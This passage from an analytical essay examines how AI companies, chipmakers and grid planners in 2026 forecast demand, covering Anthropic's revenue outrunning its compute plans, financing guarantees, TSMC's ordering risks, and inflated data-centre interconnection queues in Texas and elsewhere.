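Patel objected that a competitor who did buy $1 trillion of compute would get ahead, and that a company with a "country of geniuses" could put them to work on its own research. Amodei replied that research brings diminishing returns at that scale, and that the competitor might go bankrupt first. A company that bought too much compute could rent out the excess. That would rescue it if it had misjudged only its own sales, but if demand for AI as a whole had disappointed, its competitors would have spare compute to rent out too.

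### Revenue that came three months early

Anthropic's revenue then grew faster than in either of Amodei's cases. Both cases in the table start from $9 billion at the end of 2025, the figure in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

| 2026 | Fivefold growth | Tenfold growth | Reported run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February | $12 billion | $13 billion | About $14 billion |
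| End of May | $18 billion | $23 billion | More than $47 billion |
| End of July | $23 billion | $34 billion | More than $65 billion |
| End of September | $30 billion | $51 billion | About $71 billion |
| End of October | $34 billion | $61 billion | About $81 billion |

The February figure comes from Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, the May figure from Epoch AI, and the last two from Ehsan. The July figure is the least certain because *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relied on a single unnamed source.

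By the end of July the run rate was $65 billion, nearly double what tenfold growth implied. Tenfold growth would have taken it past that level in early November, so revenue was only about three months ahead of that path. By the end of October it was six weeks ahead. If the run rate reaches $90 billion by the end of December, a forecast of tenfold growth for 2026 will have been exactly right, but anyone who used that forecast to plan for July would have had about half the compute they needed.

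The run rate is a rough measure. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, and it says holidays can affect the result. Ehsan notes that annualising the revenue Anthropic reported for July to September gives about $68 billion. Much of the difference from $81 billion arises because revenue was higher in October than in July.

Customers wanted more than Anthropic's computers could handle. Particle News reports that the company responded by securing gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and by renting a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's businesses. Under the contract with Musk's SpaceX, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic can't use the capacity, it can give notice and owe about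 $3.75 billion for those 90 days instead of the full $45 billion. But SpaceX can also give notice and take the capacity back.

The effect on profit was what Amodei had described to Patel. A company buys its compute first, he said, so it makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. Anthropic had told investors to expect profits from 2028, but he thought they could come in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. For the second quarter the company reportedly forecast revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Revenue was $11.56 billion, 6 per cent above the forecast, and operating profit was $974 million, 74 per cent above it, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports. In the third quarter revenue rose by another 47 per cent, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

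Anthropic's compute didn't keep up with its sales over the year. Financial Express reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026, while revenue rose about 1,200 per cent. These figures imply that it spent about $1.70 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the same months of 2025, and about 57 cents in 2026.

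### Was the caution a mistake?

Most of the compute Anthropic had in the spring of 2026 came from decisions made in 2024 and 2025, because data centres take so long to build. The shortage therefore doesn't show that Anthropic ordered too little in February. That decision was about compute for 2027, and nobody knows yet how it will turn out. The shortage can be used to test the company's general policy of buying less than its fastest forecast would require.

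Revenue growth from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months is equivalent to about thirtyfold a year. In *"It surprised us"*, Clubic (2026) reports Amodei saying that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter, and that Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold growth. In February he had told Patel that the company's purchases wouldn't cover the full tenfold growth, so it may have ordered less capacity than it planned for. In hindsight, a forecast with tenfold growth near its upper limit looks too narrow, but Anthropic had only a few years of its own sales to go on.

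A wider forecast might not have changed the main orders. If Anthropic had given thirtyfold growth a one-in-five chance, it would still have had to pay its bills in the other four cases. The wider forecast would have been useful for cheaper precautions, such as paying suppliers for the right to take more capacity later, because a company that thinks thirtyfold growth is impossible has no reason to buy that right.

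Whether the caution was worth it also depends on what the shortage cost, which is hard to know because a company can't record sales it couldn't make. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, by a measure it calls net revenue retention, so the shortage didn't stop them from increasing their spending. But the figure leaves out people who never became customers because the service was slow or rationed.

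The policy looks sound on the evidence so far, mainly because Anthropic could correct its error of buying too little compute. It found a finished data centre to rent within months, whereas a company that had ordered too much would have been paying for years. If no spare data centre had existed, the shortfall would have been much more expensive.

### Planning for a range of sales

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, spends 30 to 40 per cent of his time on compute, according to *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's summary of a May 2026 interview. He plans with a "cone of uncertainty", a range of scenarios that widens as small differences in growth compound.

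Fivefold growth in a year is about 14 per cent a month, and tenfold growth is about 21 per cent. Anthropic's run rate rose 14 per cent in October, which would be fivefold growth if it continued. Over August and September together it rose 9 per cent at most, if the Reuters figure for July is right. Monthly growth varies too much for Rao to tell from one month's sales which path the company is on. If he waits six months to find out, he will have used up much of the time he needs to get the capacity built.

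According to the summary, Rao plans compute for the top of the range and moves it between uses when sales fall short. This seems to conflict with Amodei's account, in which the company buys less compute than it would need for tenfold growth. The two accounts are consistent if the top of Rao's range is the most compute the company can safely pay for, but neither man says that it is.

Moving compute between uses is easier if every chip can do every job. Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip, and Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* lists this, and the software that makes it possible, among the main sources of the company's flexibility. Suppose three products each need 100 megawatts on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and their needs are independent. A company that gives each product its own chips and builds one standard deviation above each average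 needs 390 megawatts. If the products share chips, building one standard deviation above the average total takes about 352 megawatts. The total is also easier to forecast than each product's needs. The saving shrinks if demand for all three rises together, as it might in an AI boom.

Anthropic has more room for error because it can move chips between research and serving customers. If demand is higher than expected, it can serve customers with chips meant for training new models, as long as it keeps the minimum that Rao reserves for research. If demand is lower, researchers get the spare chips. In Amodei's simplified accounts, half of a $100 billion compute budget goes to serving customers, which supports the planned revenue of $150 billion. If the research minimum were 30 per cent of the budget (the real figure isn't public), the company could raise the customers' share to 70 per cent and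 support revenue of $210 billion. Demand could therefore exceed the forecast by 40 per cent before Anthropic had to turn customers away. By July, though, its sales were about 90 per cent above the tenfold path.

### Anthropic's new commitments, and OpenAI's smaller plan

Anthropic has since promised to spend far more. In November 2025, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, between five and six times its run-rate revenue, which was then below $9 billion. A year later its commitments came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That was eleven times its run-rate revenue of $81 billion.

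The payment dates make this less alarming. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. To cover them, revenue has to rise about 45 per cent above October's run rate, and further to cover staff and other costs. Anthropic could overestimate its growth by a wide margin and still pay for what it has already ordered. Whether it can pay the roughly $450 billion due after 2030 depends on sales that nobody can forecast well. Anthropic also has to keep its customers, and Ehsan points out that usage-based revenue can fall as fast as it rose. The company warns that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

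OpenAI has reduced its initial spending plans. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when he expected annualised revenue to be a little above $20 billion by the end of the year. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The total fell by more than half, partly because the second plan ends sooner. Average planned spending fell by about a third, from $175 billion a year to about $120 billion.

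OpenAI's later sales gave no obvious reason for a smaller plan. Epoch AI puts the company's annualised revenue above $25 billion in February. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, puts it close to $70 billion by late September. If that figure is right, OpenAI lowered its plans a few months before its revenue nearly tripled. As with Anthropic's caution, the later growth doesn't make the reduction wrong.

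### Companies that can afford to build too much

The large cloud companies say building too little is the worse mistake. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting, since the company could find other uses for the equipment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly.

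They can say this because an error that would ruin an AI company would only reduce their profits. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt of compute at $10–15 billion a year. At the start of 2026, an idle gigawatt would have used up all of Anthropic's revenue. Amazon's cloud business took in $45.98 billion in the third quarter, according to Ehsan, so a year of the same idle capacity would cost it about one month's sales. Its cloud sales were also growing at 39 per cent a year. If that growth continued, customers would fill the extra capacity within a year even if Amazon had built a third too much, so it doesn't have to predict demand very closely as long as demand keeps growing.

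The companies' budgets fit their statements. Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to about $220 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). Alphabet raised its plan from up to $185 billion to $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*).

Still, the cloud companies' view of demand isn't independent of the AI companies' view. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it compute. Some of the money they invest in Anthropic returns to them as cloud sales, and Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment. A slump at Anthropic would reduce the value of Amazon's stake and its cloud sales at the same time. Neither Amazon nor Alphabet has published an estimate of how much spare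 capacity it would have if that happened.

### Who pays if the forecast is wrong

For most of the data centres AI companies use, other firms borrow the money, build or buy what is needed, and repay the debt from the AI companies' rent. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of such debt to Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged in early 2026 before the company's revenue rose sharply.

The largest piece is $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors led by the fund manager Apollo, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the systems together with Google, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, reportedly up to a cap of $29 billion, if Anthropic stops paying and selling the equipment doesn't raise enough. The other $4.5 billion has no such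 guarantee, and its lenders are repaid last.

If Anthropic had to repay the whole debt in equal payments over five years at about 6 per cent interest, it would owe roughly $8 billion a year. That was nearly all of its revenue at the end of 2025 and about a tenth of its run rate in October 2026. A lender looking at the deal in January had to believe that Anthropic would grow a great deal, whereas by November the lender only had to believe that the company wouldn't collapse.

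Interest rates give a rough idea of what the guarantee is worth. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 per cent and the unguaranteed debt pays 8.5 per cent. If a default would cost the unprotected lenders everything and the protected ones nothing, the extra interest makes up for a default risk of about 2.5 per cent a year. If the unprotected lenders would get half their money back, it makes up for about 5 per cent. Lenders normally want some reward for bearing risk, so they probably think a default is less likely than these figures suggest. They can decide without knowing whether Anthropic's revenue in 2028 will be $100 billion or $200 billion, but they need to know whether the chance of its failing to pay is above or below a few per cent a year. They have hardly any record from which to judge that chance.

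Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a company that runs computing sites, will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, Fluidstack's ten-year lease on each building begins only when the developer, TeraWulf, finishes and delivers it. The debt for that site carries 7.75 per cent interest. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible delays and for the limits on Google's guarantee.

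Each contract shifts the loss from a particular forecasting error to someone else. TeraWulf loses money if construction runs late. Lenders, Broadcom and Google lose money if customers don't appear and the tenants can't pay. Anthropic's shareholders would also lose money then, but no more than their shares are worth, which gives them a reason to accept larger orders than they would if they had to pay the whole bill.

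The guarantees make borrowing easier, but they don't make demand more certain, and they put the risk on companies badly placed to bear it. Broadcom would have to pay when Anthropic couldn't use its chips, which is when Broadcom would probably be selling fewer chips to everyone else. Broadcom's exposure may also grow. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic could issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, and that AMD, Broadcom, Google and others were expected to invest a combined $26 billion in the company.

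Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, and the deals support this as long as revenue keeps growing. They are weaker evidence about a downturn, because no large AI company has yet stopped paying on such contracts. Investors have begun to worry that rising interest rates will make it harder for data-centre developers to borrow, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026).

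### Chipmakers and doubtful orders

TSMC has to commit earlier than any of its customers, and it sees their demand only through their orders, which are a poor guide in a shortage. A buyer who needs 100 chips and expects to receive half of any order will ask for 200. A cloud company might also order chips from two designers, meaning to keep whichever arrive first. If TSMC makes both, it receives two sets of orders for the same demand. If it builds enough capacity to fill every order, its customers will cancel the ones they no longer need.

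In January 2026, an analyst asked TSMC's C.C. Wei about fears of an AI bubble. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real, because TSMC had to invest $52–56 billion that year. Investing carelessly, he said, would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". He said he didn't know whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, but AI demand looked endless to him.

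He had spent the previous three or four months talking to TSMC's customers and to their customers, the cloud companies. He asked what they used AI for, looked at evidence that it was helping their businesses, and checked their finances, reporting that "they are very rich". He also asked whether they would have enough electricity, turbines, server racks and cooling equipment, because customers might not want chips the following year if they couldn't run them.

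Talking to the cloud companies should catch some duplicated orders, because each company knows how many chips it wants in total. It is a weaker check on whether that total is sensible, because the cloud companies were asking TSMC directly for capacity and so had a strong incentive to sound confident. Their wealth shows that they can pay for the chips, but not that they will still want them in 2029. Some of their forecasts also depend on AI companies such as Anthropic, whose investors include TSMC, according to NDTV Profit.

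Money paid in advance is better evidence of demand than a conversation with the buyer. Suppose a duplicate order would earn the buyer $60 for each chip it turns out to need. If cancelling is free, the order is worth placing however unlikely the buyer is to need the chips. If the chipmaker keeps a deposit of $20 a chip when the buyer cancels, the order is worth placing only if the chance of needing the chips is above 25 per cent. A larger deposit raises that threshold. A long-term agreement with a minimum purchase has the same effect on several years of orders, provided the buyer stays in business.

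TSMC can also plan in ways that reduce the harm from forecasting errors. It told investors in January that it was converting some 5-nanometre production lines to its newer 3-nanometre technology, and that it could shift work among three generations of technology. As with Anthropic's interchangeable chips, this flexibility means the company needs to forecast total demand more closely than demand for each generation.

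TSMC's profit margins give a rough idea of how much it should build. In the simplest newsvendor model, where an unsold item is worthless, the percentile of demand to build for (the critical fractile) equals the gross margin. If something sells for $100 and costs $34 to make, a missed sale loses $66 and an unsold item loses $34, so the seller should build for the 66th percentile. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and its long-term target is 56 per cent or more. These margins are only an approximate guide to the right percentile, because a factory runs for many years and its newest technology earns less at first, but they suggest building somewhat above the middle forecast and well below the highest one.

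TSMC's forecasts of its own sales have been much closer than Anthropic's. In January it expected revenue to grow by close to 30 per cent in 2026, and by October it expected 44 per cent, which would make the year's revenue about 11 per cent higher than the January forecast implied. This is weak evidence of how well TSMC predicts demand, because in a shortage its sales depend mainly on how much its factories can produce.

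In July, TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to $60–64 billion. Morningstar (2026) saw this as a response to the cloud companies' higher budgets for 2027. In October, TSMC raised its sales forecast but kept the budget unchanged, and said it was too early to give a figure for later years. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the October call, reports that analysts' estimates for 2027 averaged $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. Because TSMC sets its budget a year at a time, it can respond to new information before committing the next year's spending, although each year's spending still takes years to add to supply.

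Wei sounded bolder by then. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way, and he said the company did not intend to leave business to others. TSMC was also discussing Terafab, Musk's chip factory project. Underbuilding is more expensive for TSMC when a customer can build its own factory, because the lost sales might never return.

Memory makers face the same problem with less protection, because much of what they make is interchangeable with their competitors' products. When they all build too much, the price falls on everything they sell. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won for 2023, after customers who had stocked up during the pandemic cut their orders. In October 2026 Samsung forecast third-quarter operating profit more than 780 per cent higher than a year earlier, according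 to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), but its shares fell because investors had hoped for more.

Profits like these give every memory maker a reason to expand, so each has to guess how much the others will build as well as how much customers will buy. A purchase agreement that fixes only the quantity doesn't help much if the price can still collapse. To borrow safely for a new factory, a memory maker also needs its customers to guarantee a minimum price or pay part of the cost in advance.

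## How do grid planners act on data-centre forecasts they know to be inflated?

Electricity planners have the same problem as chipmakers, because customers who fear a shortage ask for more than they need. By August 2026 developers had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to connect 474 GW of new demand, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. ERCOT's record demand is 91 GW, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports.

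A utility has less freedom than TSMC to turn down doubtful orders. It has to serve the customers in its territory, and if it builds a power plant that isn't needed, its other customers usually pay for it. Planners therefore have to decide how much of the queue to treat as real before they know which data centres developers will build.

### How a request becomes a forecast

Utilities forecast ordinary demand from past use, the weather and the local economy. They then add very large customers, such as data centres, one by one. Most of these customers have asked for a connection but haven't signed a contract, so the utility gives each request a probability based on how far along it is.

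Suppose a utility has contracts for 1,000 MW, is negotiating another 3,000 MW and has early enquiries for 10,000 MW. If it gives these groups probabilities of 90, 40 and 10 per cent, it adds 3,100 MW to its forecast. The total should be 2,600 MW if the right figure for early enquiries is 5 per cent, and 4,100 MW if it is 20 per cent. The forecast depends heavily on the probability that the utility knows least about. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) points out that utilities have only a short record of how many such customers drop out.

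A small utility's forecast can be poor even if it assigns the right probability to each request. If it has five requests for 200 MW, each with a one-in-five chance of going ahead, the average outcome is 200 MW, but it has about a one-in-three chance of getting nothing and a one-in-four chance of getting 400 MW or more. A utility with a hundred such requests should expect 4,000 MW, and would usually be within 800 MW of that if the projects were independent. They aren't fully independent, since a slump in AI would stop many at once. A study of southeastern utilities on the website of ACEEE, a non-profit research group that promotes energy efficiency, simulates many possible outcomes and gives a distribution instead of a single figure.

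Planners also have to estimate each new site's load factor, which is its average electricity use divided by its peak use. Duke Energy plans for 80 per cent at large new sites, and Dominion Energy measured 82 per cent in Virginia in 2024, but the Californian utility PG&E found an average of 67 per cent, according to *Data Centers*, by Energy Bad Boys. Duke expects 5,914 MW of new large customers by 2034, so the gap between 80 and 67 per cent is about 770 MW of average use. This affects how many units of electricity Duke can sell and spread its costs over. Energy Bad Boys also use load factors to estimate how much firm supply Duke needs, which is riskier, because power plants have to cover peak use.

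### Why the queue is too long

Because data centres are quicker to build than the power plants and lines that supply them, developers ask several utilities for a connection and build wherever they can get one soonest. London Economics quotes a former senior director at Google who said there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres under construction. At that ratio, the 474 GW requested in Texas would shrink to between 47 and 95 GW. Adding the lower figure to the state's record demand would still raise it by half, and adding the higher one would double it.

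If a developer wants one data centre and applies to five utilities, each utility sees a project with a site, a plan and a customer. If each gives the project a 50 per cent chance, their forecasts add up to two and a half data centres. Each would have to use 20 per cent for the total to be one, but no utility can see the other applications. Environmental and consumer groups cited by London Economics say that PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, can't tell whether a developer has applied for the same project in more than one utility's territory.

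Utilities have little reason to question these forecasts. In much of the country, a utility may charge customers for the cost of a new plant plus a return for its shareholders. As an illustration, if shareholders fund half of a $1 billion plant and the regulator allows them a 10 per cent return, they earn $50 million in the first year. Regulators can refuse to let a utility recover money it spent imprudently, but a utility that built for customers who had asked for power has a good defence.

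Georgia Power cut its projected additions by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025. Staff at Georgia's Public Service Commission counted 33 data-centre projects, with 11.3 GW of demand, that had left the company's list since its 2023 plan. The commission still approved almost 10 GW of new generating capacity, nearly 6 GW of it gas, according to *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*, a brief from RMI, a research group that promotes clean energy. The plan allows for 15.6 GW of demand from 32 customers, so a few cancellations could leave much of the new capacity idle.

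### Texas stops to check

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in ERCOT's queue. ERCOT responded the same day by pausing both Batch Zero, its first study of large customers as a group, and approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Officials expected to examine 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). By December ERCOT was dealing with more than 400.

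ERCOT kept sorting the requests during the pause. In September it told utilities which projects had provisionally qualified.

| Provisional result | Projects | Requested demand | Multiple of record demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 GW | 0.7 |
| To share out after the study ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 GW | 1.4 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW | 3.3 |

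The three groups add up to 496.5 GW, slightly more than the August queue, so the two counts don't cover quite the same requests. Even with 61 per cent of the demand excluded, the remaining requests still total more than twice the record. The excluded projects had failed to qualify for Batch Zero and have to wait for a later study, but ERCOT hadn't found that they were fake.

ERCOT can run Batch Zero without knowing exactly how much of the 194 GW is real. It works out what the grid can reliably support and divides that among the projects in the middle group. A project may get all it asked for, part of it, or nothing until the next batch (ERCOT, *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users*, 2026). If the grid can take another 40 GW, ERCOT has 40 GW to share out whether genuine demand is 100 GW or 190 GW. The main danger is that a speculative project gets capacity that a real one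 could have used.

The audit had produced no published findings about demand by 3 December. ERCOT had sent developers more than 250 questions, and 95 per cent of the projects had replied (KEDT, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*, 2026). Only six had said they were willing to publish their answers. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present the results a week later. No public notice had lifted the grid pause by 28 November, although the state's environmental agency had resumed issuing permits. Checking the queue has also delayed other planning, and officials warned in August that the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

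### What the national forecasts count

National forecasts vary too widely to be much of a check on a local queue. RMI has put the electricity that American data centres will use in 2030 at 200 to more than 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh). At a load factor of 80 per cent, each gigawatt of peak demand uses about 7 TWh a year, so the range corresponds to roughly 29 to 143 GW.

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. CIO Dive reports estimates from the US Department of Energy and the equipment maker Schneider Electric, and Energy Bad Boys quotes growth rates from the consultancy Grid Strategies.

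| Forecaster | Forecast | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| London Economics | 65 GW in 2030, up from just under 9 GW in 2024 | The sum of planners' own data-centre forecasts, for areas with 77 per cent of US generating capacity |
| Department of Energy | About 50 GW by 2030 | New peak capacity needed for data centres, half of the 100 GW needed for all users |
| Schneider Electric | 16 to 65 GW in 2030 | Power for AI alone |
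| Grid Strategies | Electricity use up 5.7 per cent a year and peak demand up 3.7 per cent a year, for five years | All electricity users, from utilities' forecasts |

Grid Strategies' growth rates imply that after five years the country will use 32 per cent more electricity and its peak demand will be 20 per cent higher. Use rises faster than the peak because data centres run day and night, so part of their demand comes when existing power plants have capacity to spare. Planners therefore can't determine how many plants to build from a forecast of electricity use alone.

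Even the estimates for 2024 differ widely. London Economics' total is under 9 GW, but the IEA put the installed capacity of American data centres at 42 GW. The IEA counts what every data centre could draw if fully equipped. London Economics adds up what planners report for the areas that publish a figure, and some of those planners probably leave out older or smaller sites. Comparing one group's 2030 figure with the other's 2024 figure would give a meaningless growth rate.

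### A check against the supply of chips

In work for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental advocacy group, the consultancy London Economics asked whether manufacturers could make enough chips for every data centre in the planners' forecasts. A data centre is of little use without chips, so chip supply is a limit that no developer can avoid.

It first added up the forecasts, using the low case wherever planners gave a range, and found growth of 57 GW between 2025 and 2030. It then estimated that each new AI chip adds about 1,500 watts of demand in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030, including cooling, storage and networking. At those rates, the forecasts would require an average of 5.8 million new chips a year. Finally, it estimated global supply by assuming that shipments of data-centre chips would grow by an average of 10.7 per cent a year, from 3.85 million in 2023 to 7.9 million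 in 2030. That output would supply 63 GW of new data centres worldwide. The United States would need 90 per cent of it to meet the forecasts, although the country has less than half of the world's data-centre capacity today.

The result depends mostly on the growth rate. London Economics took its rates from forecasts for the whole chip industry, including chips for phones and cars. Output of AI chips can grow much faster than that, because manufacturers can switch production lines to them. The table changes only how fast output grows after 2025.

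| Yearly growth in AI chips after 2025 | New demand the chips could supply, 2025–2030 | Share the US would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent, slowing to 7.6 (London Economics) | 63 GW | 90 per cent |
| 30 per cent | About 108 GW | 53 per cent |
| 55 per cent | About 200 GW | 28 per cent |

The 55 per cent rate is close to TSMC's January forecast for its AI-chip revenue. Some of that growth will come from higher prices and larger chips, so the number of chips should grow more slowly. Even at 30 per cent a year, the planners' forecasts would require only slightly more than America's present share. If the regions missing from the sum expect proportional growth, the country would need a share of about 69 per cent, which is unlikely but no longer absurd.

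Chip supply is therefore weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seemed in 2025. A national planner who kept the growth rate up to date could still use it. It can't help Georgia Power much, because even an exact count of the world's chips wouldn't show how many are going to Georgia.

### Past errors, and the case against too much caution

American utilities have built before for demand that never came. In the 1970s they expected electricity use to grow by about 7 per cent a year, but it grew by 3 or 4 per cent. If growth is 3.5 per cent, a forecast of 7 per cent overshoots demand by 39 per cent after ten years. Customers used less than expected after energy prices rose sharply, but utilities had already committed billions of dollars to coal and nuclear plants. Bondholders lost more than $2 billion on abandoned nuclear projects in Washington state.

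In the late 1990s, forecasters also expected the internet to use far more electricity than it did. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at Berkeley, says computing use rose twentyfold while its electricity consumption less than doubled (Broadband Breakfast, *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated*, 2026). A forecaster who predicted the growth in computing correctly but assumed electricity use would rise in proportion would have overestimated that use more than tenfold.

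The recent evidence is more mixed. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Bipartisan Policy Center, February 2025) found no rapid growth in national electricity use, although utilities had sharply raised their forecasts. Other forecasters have since raised theirs too. In *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, Carter, King and colleagues (2026) modelled data-centre demand growing 30 per cent faster to 2030 than in their earlier middle estimate. Expected demand growth in Dominion's part of Virginia rose from 2.2 per cent in 2022 to 6.3 per cent in 2025. Borenstein thinks the queues are inflated, but he also says current growth exceeds the surge from home air conditioning in the 1950s.

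Much of this evidence is revised forecasts, not measurements of electricity use showing that the cautious forecasts were too low. Demand from AI companies' customers is better evidence. Anthropic planned for tenfold growth, got more than that in the first half of 2026, and ran short of compute. A planner who had cut the company's electricity requests because tenfold growth sounded too high would have made the shortage worse.

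Slow construction is also hard to interpret. Sightline Climate, which tracks 777 data-centre projects with 190 GW of demand, estimates that up to half of those due by 2026 may not open by the end of the year, according to RMI's *Planners have tools to manage large load forecast uncertainty*. Some of the delayed projects may never have been serious, while others may be waiting for a transformer. If a planner treats both kinds of delay as evidence of weak demand, the utility will build too little, and the next round of projects will have to wait too.

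### How planners discount requests

ERCOT adjusts its forecasts based on how earlier projects turned out. If data centres that asked for 100 MW drew 50 MW at their peak, for example, a planner could count new requests at half their size. This discount corrects for developers who exaggerate, but it also carries any past delays from equipment shortages into the forecast. It also relies on new applicants resembling old ones, although the prospect of a shortage has drawn in many more applicants.

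Texas now asks for evidence as well. Under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, a developer has to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, show that it controls the site and make a financial commitment before ERCOT will study a large project. In February 2026 the state's regulators also set minimum standards for the information a utility must supply before ERCOT includes a project in its forecast. These rules should expose duplicate requests within Texas, but they won't expose duplicates in other states, which the disclosure doesn't cover.

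PJM now asks for stronger evidence about large customers expected soon. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth* reports that PJM lowered its outlook for demand growth in January 2026, weeks after it bought generating capacity at an auction in the expectation of booming demand. These auctions pay power plants in advance to be available, so customers can pay for an inflated forecast before anyone builds anything. Borenstein estimates that data-centre demand has added 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 10 to 20 per cent, to retail prices in PJM's region, but he doesn't separate the effect of real demand from that of expected demand that may never appear.

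### Asking for money instead of answers

The utility AEP Ohio had requests for 30 GW from data centres in 2024, enough to more than triple its peak demand. Ohio's regulators then approved a tariff that makes a new data centre pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The requests fell to 13 GW. RMI reports that AEP Ohio's forecast of total demand in 2030 fell by about a third after the change, and that the forecast by its sister company in Indiana fell by about half after a similar change.

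A survey can't screen out speculative projects in this way, because a developer who is unlikely to build can fill in a form as easily as one who is almost certain to. Some Texas data centres ignored an earlier state survey about their power and water use. After the state threatened to deny them a connection, 95 per cent replied, but the threat gave developers with doubtful plans no reason to withdraw.

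A payment gives developers a reason not to apply for projects they are unlikely to build, just as a deposit discourages duplicate orders for chips. If a place in the queue is worth $1 million per megawatt to a developer who builds, and costs $40,000 per megawatt to one who gives up, applying is worthwhile only if the chance of building is above about 4 per cent. The utility doesn't need to know any developer's true chance, because those with poor prospects will drop out on their own.

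The $40,000 is close to what Texas has proposed. Most large customers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to enter Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Under a draft rule described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a project that withdrew would pay the costs the utility had incurred for it and lose 80 per cent of the remaining deposit. The deposit is about 2 per cent of the cost of a new gas plant, which the head of NextEra Energy put at $2.4 million per megawatt in 2025. It should deter people with no real plans, but a developer choosing among five good sites could easily afford five deposits.

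A minimum bill also discourages customers from requesting more capacity than they need at a real site. Under the 85 per cent rule, a customer who expects to use 60 MW can reserve about 71 MW without paying for unused capacity. London Economics found minimums as low as 50 per cent elsewhere, which would let the same customer reserve 120 MW. Contract length matters just as much, and it ranged from one year to proposals for 30 years.

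Some of the 17 GW that left AEP Ohio's queue may have been real projects that moved to a state with easier terms. The tariff would then have improved Ohio's forecast but lengthened another state's queue. Requiring payment also favours rich companies over promising projects. Google was the first to accept 12-year contracts under a settlement in Ohio, and Borenstein notes that companies with large balance sheets can carry such commitments more easily than small developers. A utility might not mind, because a customer who can't afford the contract might not be able to pay its bills later, but a state that wants more competition in AI might object.

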